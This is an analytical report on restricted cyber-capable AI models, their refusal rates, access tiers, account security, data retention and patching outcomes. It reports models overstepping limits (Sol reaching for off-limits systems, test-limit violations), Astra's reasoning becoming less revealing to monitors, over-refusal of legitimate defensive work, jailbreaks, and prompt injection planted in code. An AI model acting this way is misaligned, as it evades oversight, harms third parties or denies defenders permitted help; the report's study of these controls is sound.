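OpenAI's first variant, GPT-5.4-Cyber, came out in April. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.4-Cyber, a Locked-Down AI Model for Cyber Defense* reports that it could reverse-engineer compiled software, which lets an analyst study a suspicious program without its source code. Malware analysts do this routinely, but safeguards can flag it as malicious.

The May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly a more permissive version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI didn't expect it to do better on every cyber test, and recommended that most teams use the ordinary model with loosened safeguards. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version in June. This version was also more capable, turning 39.5% of the known vulnerabilities in a test called ExploitGym into working exploits, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5.

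A model that refuses a task on such a test scores zero for it, even if it could have done the task well, so a higher score can reflect greater skill, fewer refusals or both.

GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August. It did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym but worse at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, a result OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. On a harder exploit test, Sol with Blue access did best within the standard step limit. OpenAI's results contradict Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, which reports that the Cyber model won on every task. A team that doesn't run into refusals may be better off with Sol, the general model.

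### The August 2026 test

OpenAI created a test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate to show how much less GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses. It measures how often a model responds to requests for advanced work, such as combining several exploits, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
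| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

OpenAI names these kinds of request but doesn't say how many individual requests it used or how it chose them. If it tried each request once, the smallest set that fits all four percentages has 199 requests. Of those, the standard version would have completed three, Blue four, GPT-5.5-Cyber 114 and GPT-5.6-Cyber 189, so Blue would have completed only one more than the standard version. The real set may be larger. In August OpenAI promised a system card with further results, but it doesn't appear to have published it.

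Removing the outer safeguards changed so little because the model's own refusals remained. The Blue result suggests that the model alone would complete only about 2% of these requests. With the outer safeguards on, it completed 1.5%, so they stopped about a quarter of the requests it would have completed. They may also have flagged nearly all the requests the model refused, but that made no difference to the score.

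In one of OpenAI's published examples, the user asked for code that gets around a computer's protection for stored passwords. GPT-5.6-Cyber provided it. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, and so did Sol, both with and without Blue. A red team might need such code, but few incident responders would.

We can infer almost nothing from this result about ordinary defensive work, where the model may be far more willing to help. As an invented example, suppose the model would answer 95% of a team's questions about malware and alerts, but with standard access a classifier blocks a fifth of all questions, whether or not the model would have answered them. The team would get answers to 76% of its questions with standard access and 95% with Blue. The same change could therefore make almost no difference on OpenAI's test and still be very useful to an analyst.

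Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Blue solves the problem that left Hugging Face's responders without frontier models. This is plausible for OpenAI's models, since Blue covers incident response and malware analysis, but OpenAI's test doesn't measure it. The models that Hugging Face named as refusing were Anthropic's, which Blue doesn't affect.

The 95% also isn't a success rate, because the test measures whether a model responds, and a response can contain code that doesn't work. A better test for defenders would run ordinary requests from real investigations at each access level, and check the answers as well as count refusals.

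### Four questions about a log entry

An analyst might find a log entry in which a web server started a command shell and ran a long, scrambled command. The analyst's first question would be harmless, but a thorough investigation could lead to more sensitive ones. The table shows the expected treatment of each question, based on the companies' descriptions of their tiers. It assumes that the analyst's employer owns the server and that the team has turned on its access.

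| Question | Public model | Daybreak Blue or Defense Access | Daybreak Red or Red Team Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does this entry mean, and is it suspicious? | Should answer | Should answer | Should answer |
| What does the program behind this command do, and how can we remove it? | May refuse or offer a weaker model | Should answer | Should answer |
| Can you build an exploit for this known flaw, so we can check our fix on a test server? | Likely to refuse | Depends on the provider and model | Should answer |
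| Can you try the exploit on our live server? | Likely to refuse | Likely to refuse | Should answer |

Anthropic lists alert triage among the jobs that need no approval, and OpenAI describes general defensive work as a use for standard access. But a question about a log entry could still trigger a safeguard if the analyst pastes in a page of attack commands with it. Hugging Face's requests also concerned logs, and the hosted models refused many of them.

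In May, OpenAI used a published flaw in web software to demonstrate how its models handle requests similar to the last two questions. When asked for an exploit to check a fix, standard GPT-5.5 either flagged the conversation or refused and offered alternatives, such as a tool to find affected versions and rules for searching logs. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and tested it locally. It refused to run the exploit against a live target, but GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do so.

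The alternatives the standard model offers might be enough for this analyst, who mainly needs to know whether anyone has exploited the flaw, but they wouldn't confirm that a fix works. Because Anthropic puts checking a flaw and developing an exploit in different tiers, the model's answer to an analyst with Defense Access may depend on how the request is worded. OpenAI picked its examples to show the differences between levels, and they don't establish how consistently the models behave.

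An approved analyst can also accidentally get the same treatment as a public user. In OpenAI's Codex app, the control that reduces refusals is off by default, and the analyst has to switch it on before sending the request.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a harder decision with GPT-6 Astra, because even the public version needed safeguards strong enough for a model that could carry out serious attacks. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities, has a "High" level for cybersecurity and a "Critical" level above it. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber reached High. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach Critical.

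A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

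The framework allows the release of a Critical model only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, and delayed parts of the release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then judged them sufficient and released Astra on 3 September.

The safeguards had to cover malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions. To counter malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the fixed set of jailbreak prompts was built to defeat earlier models. A 91.5% refusal rate would not be enough by itself,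 since an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI relies on classifiers and account monitoring to catch some of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

OpenAI added a monitor to guard against unauthorised actions. It reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. In a test based on the Hugging Face intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to reach off-limits systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, which makes a monitor that reads it less dependable.

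These protections can also stop legitimate work. OpenAI warned that the monitor might interrupt long tasks, even ones that seem unrelated to security. A ChatGPT or Codex user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

At launch, the public could use Astra for defensive jobs such as reviewing code for flaws, but not for creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI reserved advanced security work for a small group of testers and promised later access through Daybreak Blue.

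### Access to Astra and its successors

OpenAI has only partly kept that promise. Blue reduces refusals on Astra only if the user's organisation is also approved for Red, and the newest models require Red itself.

| Model | Blue approval only | Red approval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
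| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals after a further approval |

Approval therefore changes nothing on Astra for an individual researcher, who can't normally apply for Red, or for a hospital with only Blue approval. The hospital's analysts could use Astra for routine triage and switch to GPT-6 Sol when a safeguard stops them, but they wouldn't get Astra's full help with the investigation.

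GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, is a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research. OpenAI rates it Critical too. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), it completed 95% of the tasks in a test of exploits that work over a network, while Astra with Blue refused them all. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so the test must have had about 20.

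The two models were much closer on a website penetration-testing benchmark, where GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws and Astra found 32%. Astra's refusals therefore probably explain most of the gap on the network test, and an organisation with Red approval may get much of the benefit from Astra itself.

GPT-6 Cyber is also better than its predecessor at staying within the limits of a test. Without special instructions, it broke those limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Even a rare violation could matter if it affected another company's server. OpenAI still limits requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure or essential services, including those from approved customers.

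## Controls after approval and how access can leak

A model that answers an approved red team's requests will also answer anyone who has stolen the red team's login. A provider checks an application once, but the access may last for years, during which an employee may leave on bad terms or a key may end up in a public file. In April 2026, outsiders with help from someone at a contractor got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

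### Ways access can reach an attacker

| Route | Main controls | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen password or login | Phishing-resistant login | An intruder who controls the analyst's own computer |
| Stolen API key | Keys that expire quickly, or no keys at all | Misuse before the key expires |
| Dishonest employee | Background checks, a limit on users, monitoring | Someone with a clean record |
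| False application | Identity checks and proof of security work, then withdrawal of access | Misuse before the provider notices |
| Contractor | Company accounts and devices, a separate application for outside testers | The provider's own contractors |
| Product built on the model | Separate approval, no direct instructions from customers | Customers who influence the model indirectly |

Of these routes, only a false application has to pass the checks described earlier. In the others, the attacker uses an approval someone else obtained honestly, so stricter checks on applicants would not help much.

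### Anthropic's security requirements

Anthropic requires more protection in the higher tiers of its Cyber Verification Program:

| Requirement | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | Any kind until 15 December 2026, then phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant, with single sign-on |
| API keys | Replaced every seven days, then banned from 15 December | Replaced every seven days, but switched off in Anthropic's Console | Same as Red Team |
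| Company-domain accounts, organisation-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Managed devices with malware protection | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

A multi-factor login requires something besides a password, often a short code. A fake login page can collect both the password and the code, and the attacker can use them immediately. A phishing-resistant method, such as a physical security key, responds only to the genuine website, so the user can't give the secret away by mistake. Such methods offer little protection once malware is running on the user's computer, because the malware can act after the user logs in. This is one reason to require managed devices, which the employer configures and can inspect.

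An API key works for anyone who has a copy. Anthropic recommends replacing keys with Workload Identity Federation, which leaves no permanent secret to steal. A program proves its identity to a service the customer already uses, such as a cloud provider, and receives a temporary credential.

The change on 15 December matters because an attack can finish in much less than seven days. A thief who copies a seven-day key at a random moment can use it for 3.5 days on average. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over AISI's hardest simulated network, and about 91% of keys stolen at random moments would stay valid for at least that long (1 − 15.4/168). Replacing keys weekly could have shortened the three weeks that criminals linked to ShinyHunters spent using a victim's key, but it wouldn't have stopped an attack that took three hours. If a credential lasts only an hour, the thief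 has to keep stealing new ones or control the machine that requests them.

Applicants for Anthropic's Red Team Access attest that they replace API keys at least every seven days, but the setup instructions for the Console, where customers manage their API access, require them to turn keys off. A firm that applies for this tier should plan to work without keys.

Outbound network controls limit which outside addresses a company's machines can contact. They make it harder for a tester to attack a third party's server, and they may stop an agent that acts outside its assignment. A company that tests only its own systems can keep its list of allowed addresses short. A penetration-testing firm has to change the list for every client, which gives it more chances to make a mistake.

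A background check can reveal past convictions but can't rule out future misuse, so Anthropic also limits who can use the access. For the two higher tiers, an organisation may add only members of the team it named in its application, up to a set number. Every administrator of the organisation's Console account counts towards this limit, even one who never uses the model. If the organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone. A red team with a limit of 75 users could therefore lose access by adding a 76th during an emergency.

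Anthropic can enforce some of these rules through the Console, where a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. Those settings don't show whether an organisation carried out background checks or owns its laptops, so Anthropic relies on the organisation's attestation for these. The new requirements also don't apply to everyone immediately, because in October Anthropic told existing members of the programme that they could keep their current access under their current security terms.

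As a last control, Anthropic may narrow or remove access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. This is the main protection against anyone who has gained access through a false application, but it works only if Anthropic notices the misuse. An honest team could also lose access because of a false alarm, possibly while handling an intrusion.

### OpenAI's account and project controls

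OpenAI is currently stricter than Anthropic with individuals. It requires them to use a physical security key holding a secret that can't leave the device, so a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. OpenAI first gave existing users until 1 September, then extended the deadline to 1 October. Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login for its comparable tier from 15 December.

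A user who turns off the extra security or no longer has a qualifying key registered can lose their approval and have to verify their identity again. If they lose all their login methods, they need a saved recovery key and must wait 48 hours to finish recovering the account. OpenAI's support staff can't skip these steps. This protects users against an impostor who calls support pretending to be locked out, but it could leave a real responder without access for two days. A second physical key would avoid most of this risk.

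OpenAI limits where an organisation can use Daybreak. An administrator has to turn it on for a particular API project or group of users, and it doesn't work in the organisation's default project. The owner of a single project can't change the setting. These limits make it less likely that someone who steals a key from an unrelated project will get a model that refuses fewer requests.

Organisations with Daybreak Red must also enforce single sign-on, which lets them disable a departing employee's logins in one place. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts API requests only from network addresses the organisation has listed. This prevents someone from using a stolen key from any other address, but an intruder inside the company's network could still use it.

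OpenAI's address list restricts who can connect to the model, while Anthropic's outbound controls restrict what someone can reach with a model's help. A cautious company could use both, whichever model it has.

### Why providers keep requests and defenders object

Many of these controls fail against someone who has a valid login and an approved computer. To catch that person, a provider has to notice a change in what they ask the model to do, and one request is rarely enough to reveal it. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives an example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another, though a defender could ask either question.

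Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes another pattern, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. A system that deletes each request immediately can't count the attempts, so since 9 June Anthropic has kept requests and answers for 30 days on Mythos-class models, which include Fable. A political hacker's stolen-key campaign, which Anthropic described earlier, lasted a month. Under this policy, investigators who found it on the last day would still have had nearly all the records. An attacker who spread the work over several months would be harder to catch.

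Data retention also helps when a customer is the victim. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it has seen involved business customers' stolen credentials, and that this kind of misuse is hard to detect without monitoring those customers' traffic.

Many customers had used zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no copy of requests and answers. According to Channel Insider, Anthropic predicted in a risk report that the new rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Banks and law firms often have rules about who may see certain information. A company that starts storing its data with another firm may also have to notify its customers and change their contracts.

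Incident responders have further reasons to object to the provider keeping records of their requests, which may contain working passwords and evidence for a criminal case. A red team's requests may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Anyone who broke into the provider's records could find all of this.

Anthropic says none of its staff can read the stored conversations by default. If its automated systems flag a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days.

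Those protections are weakest for the people in this programme. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for a customer with zero data retention. A responder's most sensitive requests can contain malicious programs and attack commands, which misuse detectors are designed to find, so these requests are probably among the most likely to be flagged, stored and read by a person.

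### Exemptions and storage under the customer's control

Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in the Cyber Verification Program, except that an organisation already exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos can use the programme's models with zero data retention for its own internal work. When Anthropic announced its new storage system on 1 September, it gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready.

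The system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets the customer store the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Anthropic's employees don't have to read anything. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage.

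Only some customers have the system so far. In early December, Anthropic's *API and data retention* listed it as one of three available arrangements and said eligible organisations could use Mythos and Fable under it. The Cyber Verification Program page still said general availability was to come. Customers using the system also lose some functions, such as submitting large batches of requests for later processing.

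The delay affects defenders who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The programme normally requires people at Anthropic to review automated warnings, but Bedrock doesn't yet support this. Until the new system is widely available, only organisations exempt from data retention can use the programme through Bedrock.

OpenAI had already previewed a similar approach, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests. The requests stay on the customer's machines or, in a version OpenAI was still developing, on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives a warning with the category and severity of a suspected problem. Its staff can use the warning to decide whether to act against the account, but even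 then they can't read the requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this approach with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

Organisations have to arrange zero data retention separately from Daybreak. A project that uses GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention generally also needs Private Safety Processing.

Both systems protect confidential evidence better than ordinary retention does, but they make it harder to judge a warning. An approved red team builds exploits every day, so OpenAI learns very little from a warning labelled only "exploit development, high severity". A person who could read the requests might see that the target belongs to somebody else. OpenAI lets customers share their records to explain a warning, but a dishonest customer can refuse or share only the harmless ones.

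Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the queue of alerts from Anthropic's system. If the culprit is on the customer's security team, they may review the alert about their own activity. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores a warning. A sensible precaution would be to send alerts about the red team's use of the model to someone outside that team.

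A hospital applying for Defense Access is unlikely to have any of these options immediately. It could remove patients' names from logs before sending them to Claude, or analyse the most sensitive evidence with an open-weight model on its own machines.

### Services and products for customers

An approved firm can also give outsiders access without any theft, by selling them something built on the model. If a customer can type instructions to the model, that customer has much of the benefit of approval without having gone through the checks. This is why Anthropic requires the separate approval for external use described earlier. It distinguishes three arrangements:

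| Arrangement | Who directs the model | What the customer receives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The approved firm's staff | Finished work that staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | The firm's software | Results, but no raw output from the model | Open for defensive work, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | The customer, in at least some cases | May include raw output | Not available |

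The small penetration-testing firm described earlier would offer a managed service. An automatic scanner is a constrained product if the customer can start it and see a list of flaws but can't instruct the model. A chat assistant for the customer's own analysts would be unconstrained. Anthropic wasn't accepting applications for either kind of product in early October, but it has since opened the constrained category to Defense Access.

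The order makes sense because an employee of the approved firm in a managed service can notice that a client wants help attacking a competitor. Nobody sees each request to a scanner, so the protection depends on how narrow the product is. An attacker could still submit someone else's code and use the list of flaws that comes back. Anthropic's categories don't solve this, and the firm that runs the scanner would need to check that each customer has a right to the code.

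A customer might also influence a constrained product by planting instructions in their own code, which the model has to read. The logs in the experiments on containment carried similar instructions. Hiding the model's raw output makes such an attack less useful, because the attacker sees only what the product was designed to report.

A company can keep its internal security work in one workspace and its customers' traffic in another. The Team plan doesn't allow this split, so companies on that plan may not serve customers until Anthropic approves the service.

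OpenAI limits approved firms to internal use of Daybreak and prohibits them from reselling access or passing outsiders' requests through it. These rules block many of the ways access could leak, but they also leave small companies without the security products that an approved firm might have built for them.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a few people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg first reported this two weeks later, citing documents and a person familiar with the matter. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

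One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. Fortune (2026), summarising Bloomberg's report, says the group combined this person's access with a guess about where Anthropic had put the model. The guess relied on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, a company that supplies training data for AI. The group never applied to become a partner, so it didn't have to pass Anthropic's checks on partners.

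Anthropic told CBS News that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos model through a third-party vendor's environment (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). It said it had found no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems. The Next Web carried a similar statement.

The group reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group kept to simple jobs, such as making websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. This may explain why the access lasted so long, since a monitor that looks for dangerous requests would not have flagged these. Anthropic would have had a better chance of catching the group by checking who was using the model, because it is odd for a contractor's account to build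 websites with a restricted cyber model, even if the websites are harmless.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic had noticed the leak before journalists asked about it. The company said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it hadn't, or at least that it hadn't finished dealing with the problem. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access at the time of publication, so the leak lasted at least two weeks.

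The only public account of what changed seems to be *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin dated 28 April from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC. It says three people were involved and that Anthropic reported revoking their access and having no other concerns about access control. The bulletin doesn't guarantee its accuracy, and it dates the model's release a week late. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published its findings or explained how it changed its vendors' access.

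Several of the later requirements for customers would help prevent a similar leak at an approved organisation. Staff must use company accounts and devices, which makes it harder for a contractor to share access with friends, and outside testing firms need their own approval. But the known leak happened among Anthropic's own contractors, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic applies the same rules to them.

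### Later incidents and revoked accounts

In August 2026 OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue access from some individual users and asked them to apply again because of a technical problem in its verification process, which it says it has corrected. This suggests that the process had approved people without checking them properly, but OpenAI doesn't say so, and it hasn't said how many accounts were affected.

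The correction caused problems for some users. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user says they lost approval after more than a month. When they verified their identity again at OpenAI's request, the system marked them ineligible, and support staff said they couldn't change the result. OpenAI's help page said at the time that it didn't support retries or appeals. The current page says some users may get another attempt.

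These reports come from the users themselves, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to reject them. An approved defender can still suddenly lose access through no fault of their own, which is another reason to keep a second model ready.

AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), which relies on a single source, reports that outside researchers at the company Cathedral used an AI agent to get into some of Anthropic's internal systems. They reached sales, personnel and IT data, including staff messages. Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before the researchers reported it, that it closed the access the same day, and that the researchers didn't reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. The incident didn't expose any responder's evidence, but it helps explain why a bank or hospital might prefer to keep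 its records in its own storage rather than a provider's.

There appear to be no public reports of an attack that used an approved Daybreak or Cyber Verification account. This is only weak evidence that the controls work, because the programmes are young and a thief using an approved account looks much like its owner. The stolen API keys in Anthropic's misuse report show that criminals already want ordinary customers' access, and a key that let them use a model with fewer refusals would be worth more to them.

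## What early access for defenders has achieved

Vetting applicants, monitoring accounts and storing requests all make a model less convenient for defenders. Developers justify these restrictions mainly by the head start that defenders get in return. The argument has four premises:

1. Defenders get a new capability before attackers do.
2. They use it to find flaws in their software, or intruders in their networks.
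3. They fix what they find in time.
4. Attackers get a comparable capability only later.

All four have to hold. A company that finds 1,000 flaws gains very little from being first if it hasn't fixed them by the time attackers catch up.

### Origins of the argument

Part of the reasoning for early access comes from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which argues that limiting what AI systems can do will become less feasible and less effective over time, so society also has to adapt to the risks. On this view, a restriction is temporary, and its value depends on what people do before it stops working. Some researchers call this period, from the first demonstration of a dangerous capability until it is widely available, an adaptation buffer.

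In May 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, applied similar ideas to cybersecurity. Its report introduced the term "differential access" for shaping who gets AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Low-risk capabilities would go to as many defenders as possible, and the most dangerous ones only to a few. Ee and Kraprayoon, who co-wrote the report, point out in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that it also proposed small coalitions of AI developers and companies such as Apple and CrowdStrike to test and patch software. Both companies joined Glasswing a year later.

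Anthropic made much the same case when it launched Glasswing, warning that such capabilities would soon spread to people who might misuse them. Its security researchers expected defenders to benefit more in the long run, but thought attackers could have the advantage at first if developers released these models carelessly.

Ee and Kraprayoon add that defenders can waste a head start. They compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which gives people time to make and distribute a vaccine but can't replace it. A water utility with access to a powerful model still needs tools that work on its equipment and staff who can supervise them.

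### How much a lead is worth

A simple model shows how the lead and the speed of patching interact. Suppose defenders find every flaw on the first day, and the share they have fixed after *T* days is:

1 − e^(−*T*/90)

With an average fix time of 90 days, a 30-day lead lets defenders fix about 28% of the flaws before attackers catch up, and a 120-day lead lets them fix about 74%.

If the average fix takes 30 days instead, the shares rise to 63% and 98%. The shares depend only on the ratio of the lead to the average fixing time, so patching three times as fast raises them as much as tripling the lead. Faster patching is the more dependable of the two, because developers have limited control over when a rival releases a comparable model.

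The model overstates the protection from early access because it leaves out the time users take to install patches. If installation takes another 90 days on average, a 120-day lead protects about 38% of machines and a 30-day lead protects less than 5%. If defenders also find only half the flaws that attackers will later look for, those figures halve.

Publishing a patch can increase the danger for a while, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the flaw was. If users take 30 days on average to install a patch and an attacker needs two days to develop an attack from it, about 94% of machines are still exposed when the attack is ready. If most machines update automatically and the average falls to two days, the share falls to 37%.

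The software industry allows for this delay. According to Anthropic, researchers conventionally publish the details of a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. But IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that many systems remain unpatched for months or years.

Some attacks in October 2026 came after a patch was available. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that Plex, which makes media server software, fixed four flaws in early August. On 20 October, CISA, the US cyber defence agency, listed them as exploited. GitLab, which hosts software projects, fixed another flaw on 12 October, and attackers targeted the Alpine Linux project eight days later. It isn't clear whether the attackers learned of the flaws from the patches, but installing the patches promptly would have helped in both cases.

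### Flaws found, confirmed, reported and patched

The programmes' headline figures count different things. A model may flag a flaw that isn't real, and months may pass before anyone reports a real flaw to the software's maintainers, and longer before it is fixed.

| Programme | Found | Confirmed | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners, May 2026 | More than 10,000 rated high or critical | No total published | No total published | No total published |
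| Anthropic's open-source scans, 2 November 2026 | 37,966 candidates | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | 5,087 | 629 |
| Codex Security, June 2026 | No total published | No total published | Not applicable, since customers scan their own code | 70,000 marked fixed by people, 500,000 judged fixed by software |
| Patch the Planet, latest tally | 2,055 issues | Engineers review each security issue | 2,055 | 472 |

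Anthropic announced the Glasswing figure about six weeks after the launch. It credits the total to its partners in one part of the announcement and to itself and the partners together in another, so it is unclear whether the figure includes Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. Most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws. Cloudflare, for example, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

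Mozilla provides better evidence of protection because it counted the flaws it fixed. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Some of the severity ratings may also be wrong. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 of them real, but agreed with the rating for only 1,094, or 62% of those examined. If the partners' 10,000 findings had unchecked ratings of the same quality, about 6,200 of those ratings would be correct. The partners may have already removed the mistakes, but Anthropic doesn't explain how they counted.

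Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that counts findings from its open-source scans at each stage. The 37,966 candidates are suspected bugs flagged by a Claude model. Outside firms had reviewed about a sixth of them by November and confirmed 94.2% of those. The confirmed findings include duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Another 3,225 findings went to maintainers without outside review, so some may be false alarms. A finding counts as patched when the project accepts a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

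Codex Security, OpenAI's product for scanning customers' code, found nearly 800 critical and more than 10,500 high-severity flaws in tests before its March release, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026). OpenAI reported more than 3,000 fixes early on. By June, it reported that people had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed and that software had classified more than 500,000 as fixed, across 30,000 codebases.

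The 70,000 is the safer figure to use, because software may count a finding as fixed when a developer deleted the code for some other reason. OpenAI doesn't break down either June figure by severity, so neither is directly comparable with Glasswing's 10,000 serious flaws.

These products also weaken the case for restricting access, because companies can use them to fix many flaws without a restricted model, at least in code they own. OpenAI offered Codex Security to ordinary business customers from March. Anthropic's similar product, Claude Security, used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

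OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme does more of the repair work itself. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits review each security finding before a maintainer sees it, then write and test patches. In its first week, the programme produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 issue reports across 19 projects, and Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) adds that many more findings were still confidential. Trail of Bits' latest tally covers 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Engineers had written patches for 679 of these issues, and projects had accepted patches for 472, or 23% of the total.

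The equivalent share for Anthropic's open-source reports is 12%. Supplying a patch probably explains part of the difference, since it saves the maintainer most of the work. But the projects in Patch the Planet had chosen to take part, and Patch the Planet's "issues" may include problems less serious than a vulnerability. Two thirds of those issues had no patch yet, even with engineers assigned to help.

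### Whether maintainers could keep up

Anthropic's public dashboard shows that open-source projects are patching flaws much more slowly than the company reports them. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, reports that it listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches on 22 May. By 2 November the totals were 5,087 and 629. In those 164 days, Anthropic added about 21 reports a day, while projects added just over three patches. Clearing the remaining 4,458 reports at that rate would take nearly four years.

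In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90-day disclosure window, Anthropic was probably missing some unannounced patches, and maintainers were overloaded. The 90 days have now passed for every flaw reported by May, so the first reason no longer applies to them.

The patching model allows a rough estimate of the delay. If fixes took 90 days on average, projects would have patched about 84% of May's 1,596 flaws by November, or roughly 1,340. They had patched only 629, including flaws reported after May. Even if all 629 were from the May group, that would be 39%, which implies an average of about 330 days. This estimate is too pessimistic if many of the reports were mistakes or duplicates that nobody will fix, or if Anthropic missed many patches.

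Anthropic also said in May that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. At the time, projects had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported. The average presumably covers only those 75 and leaves out the bugs that were slower to patch.

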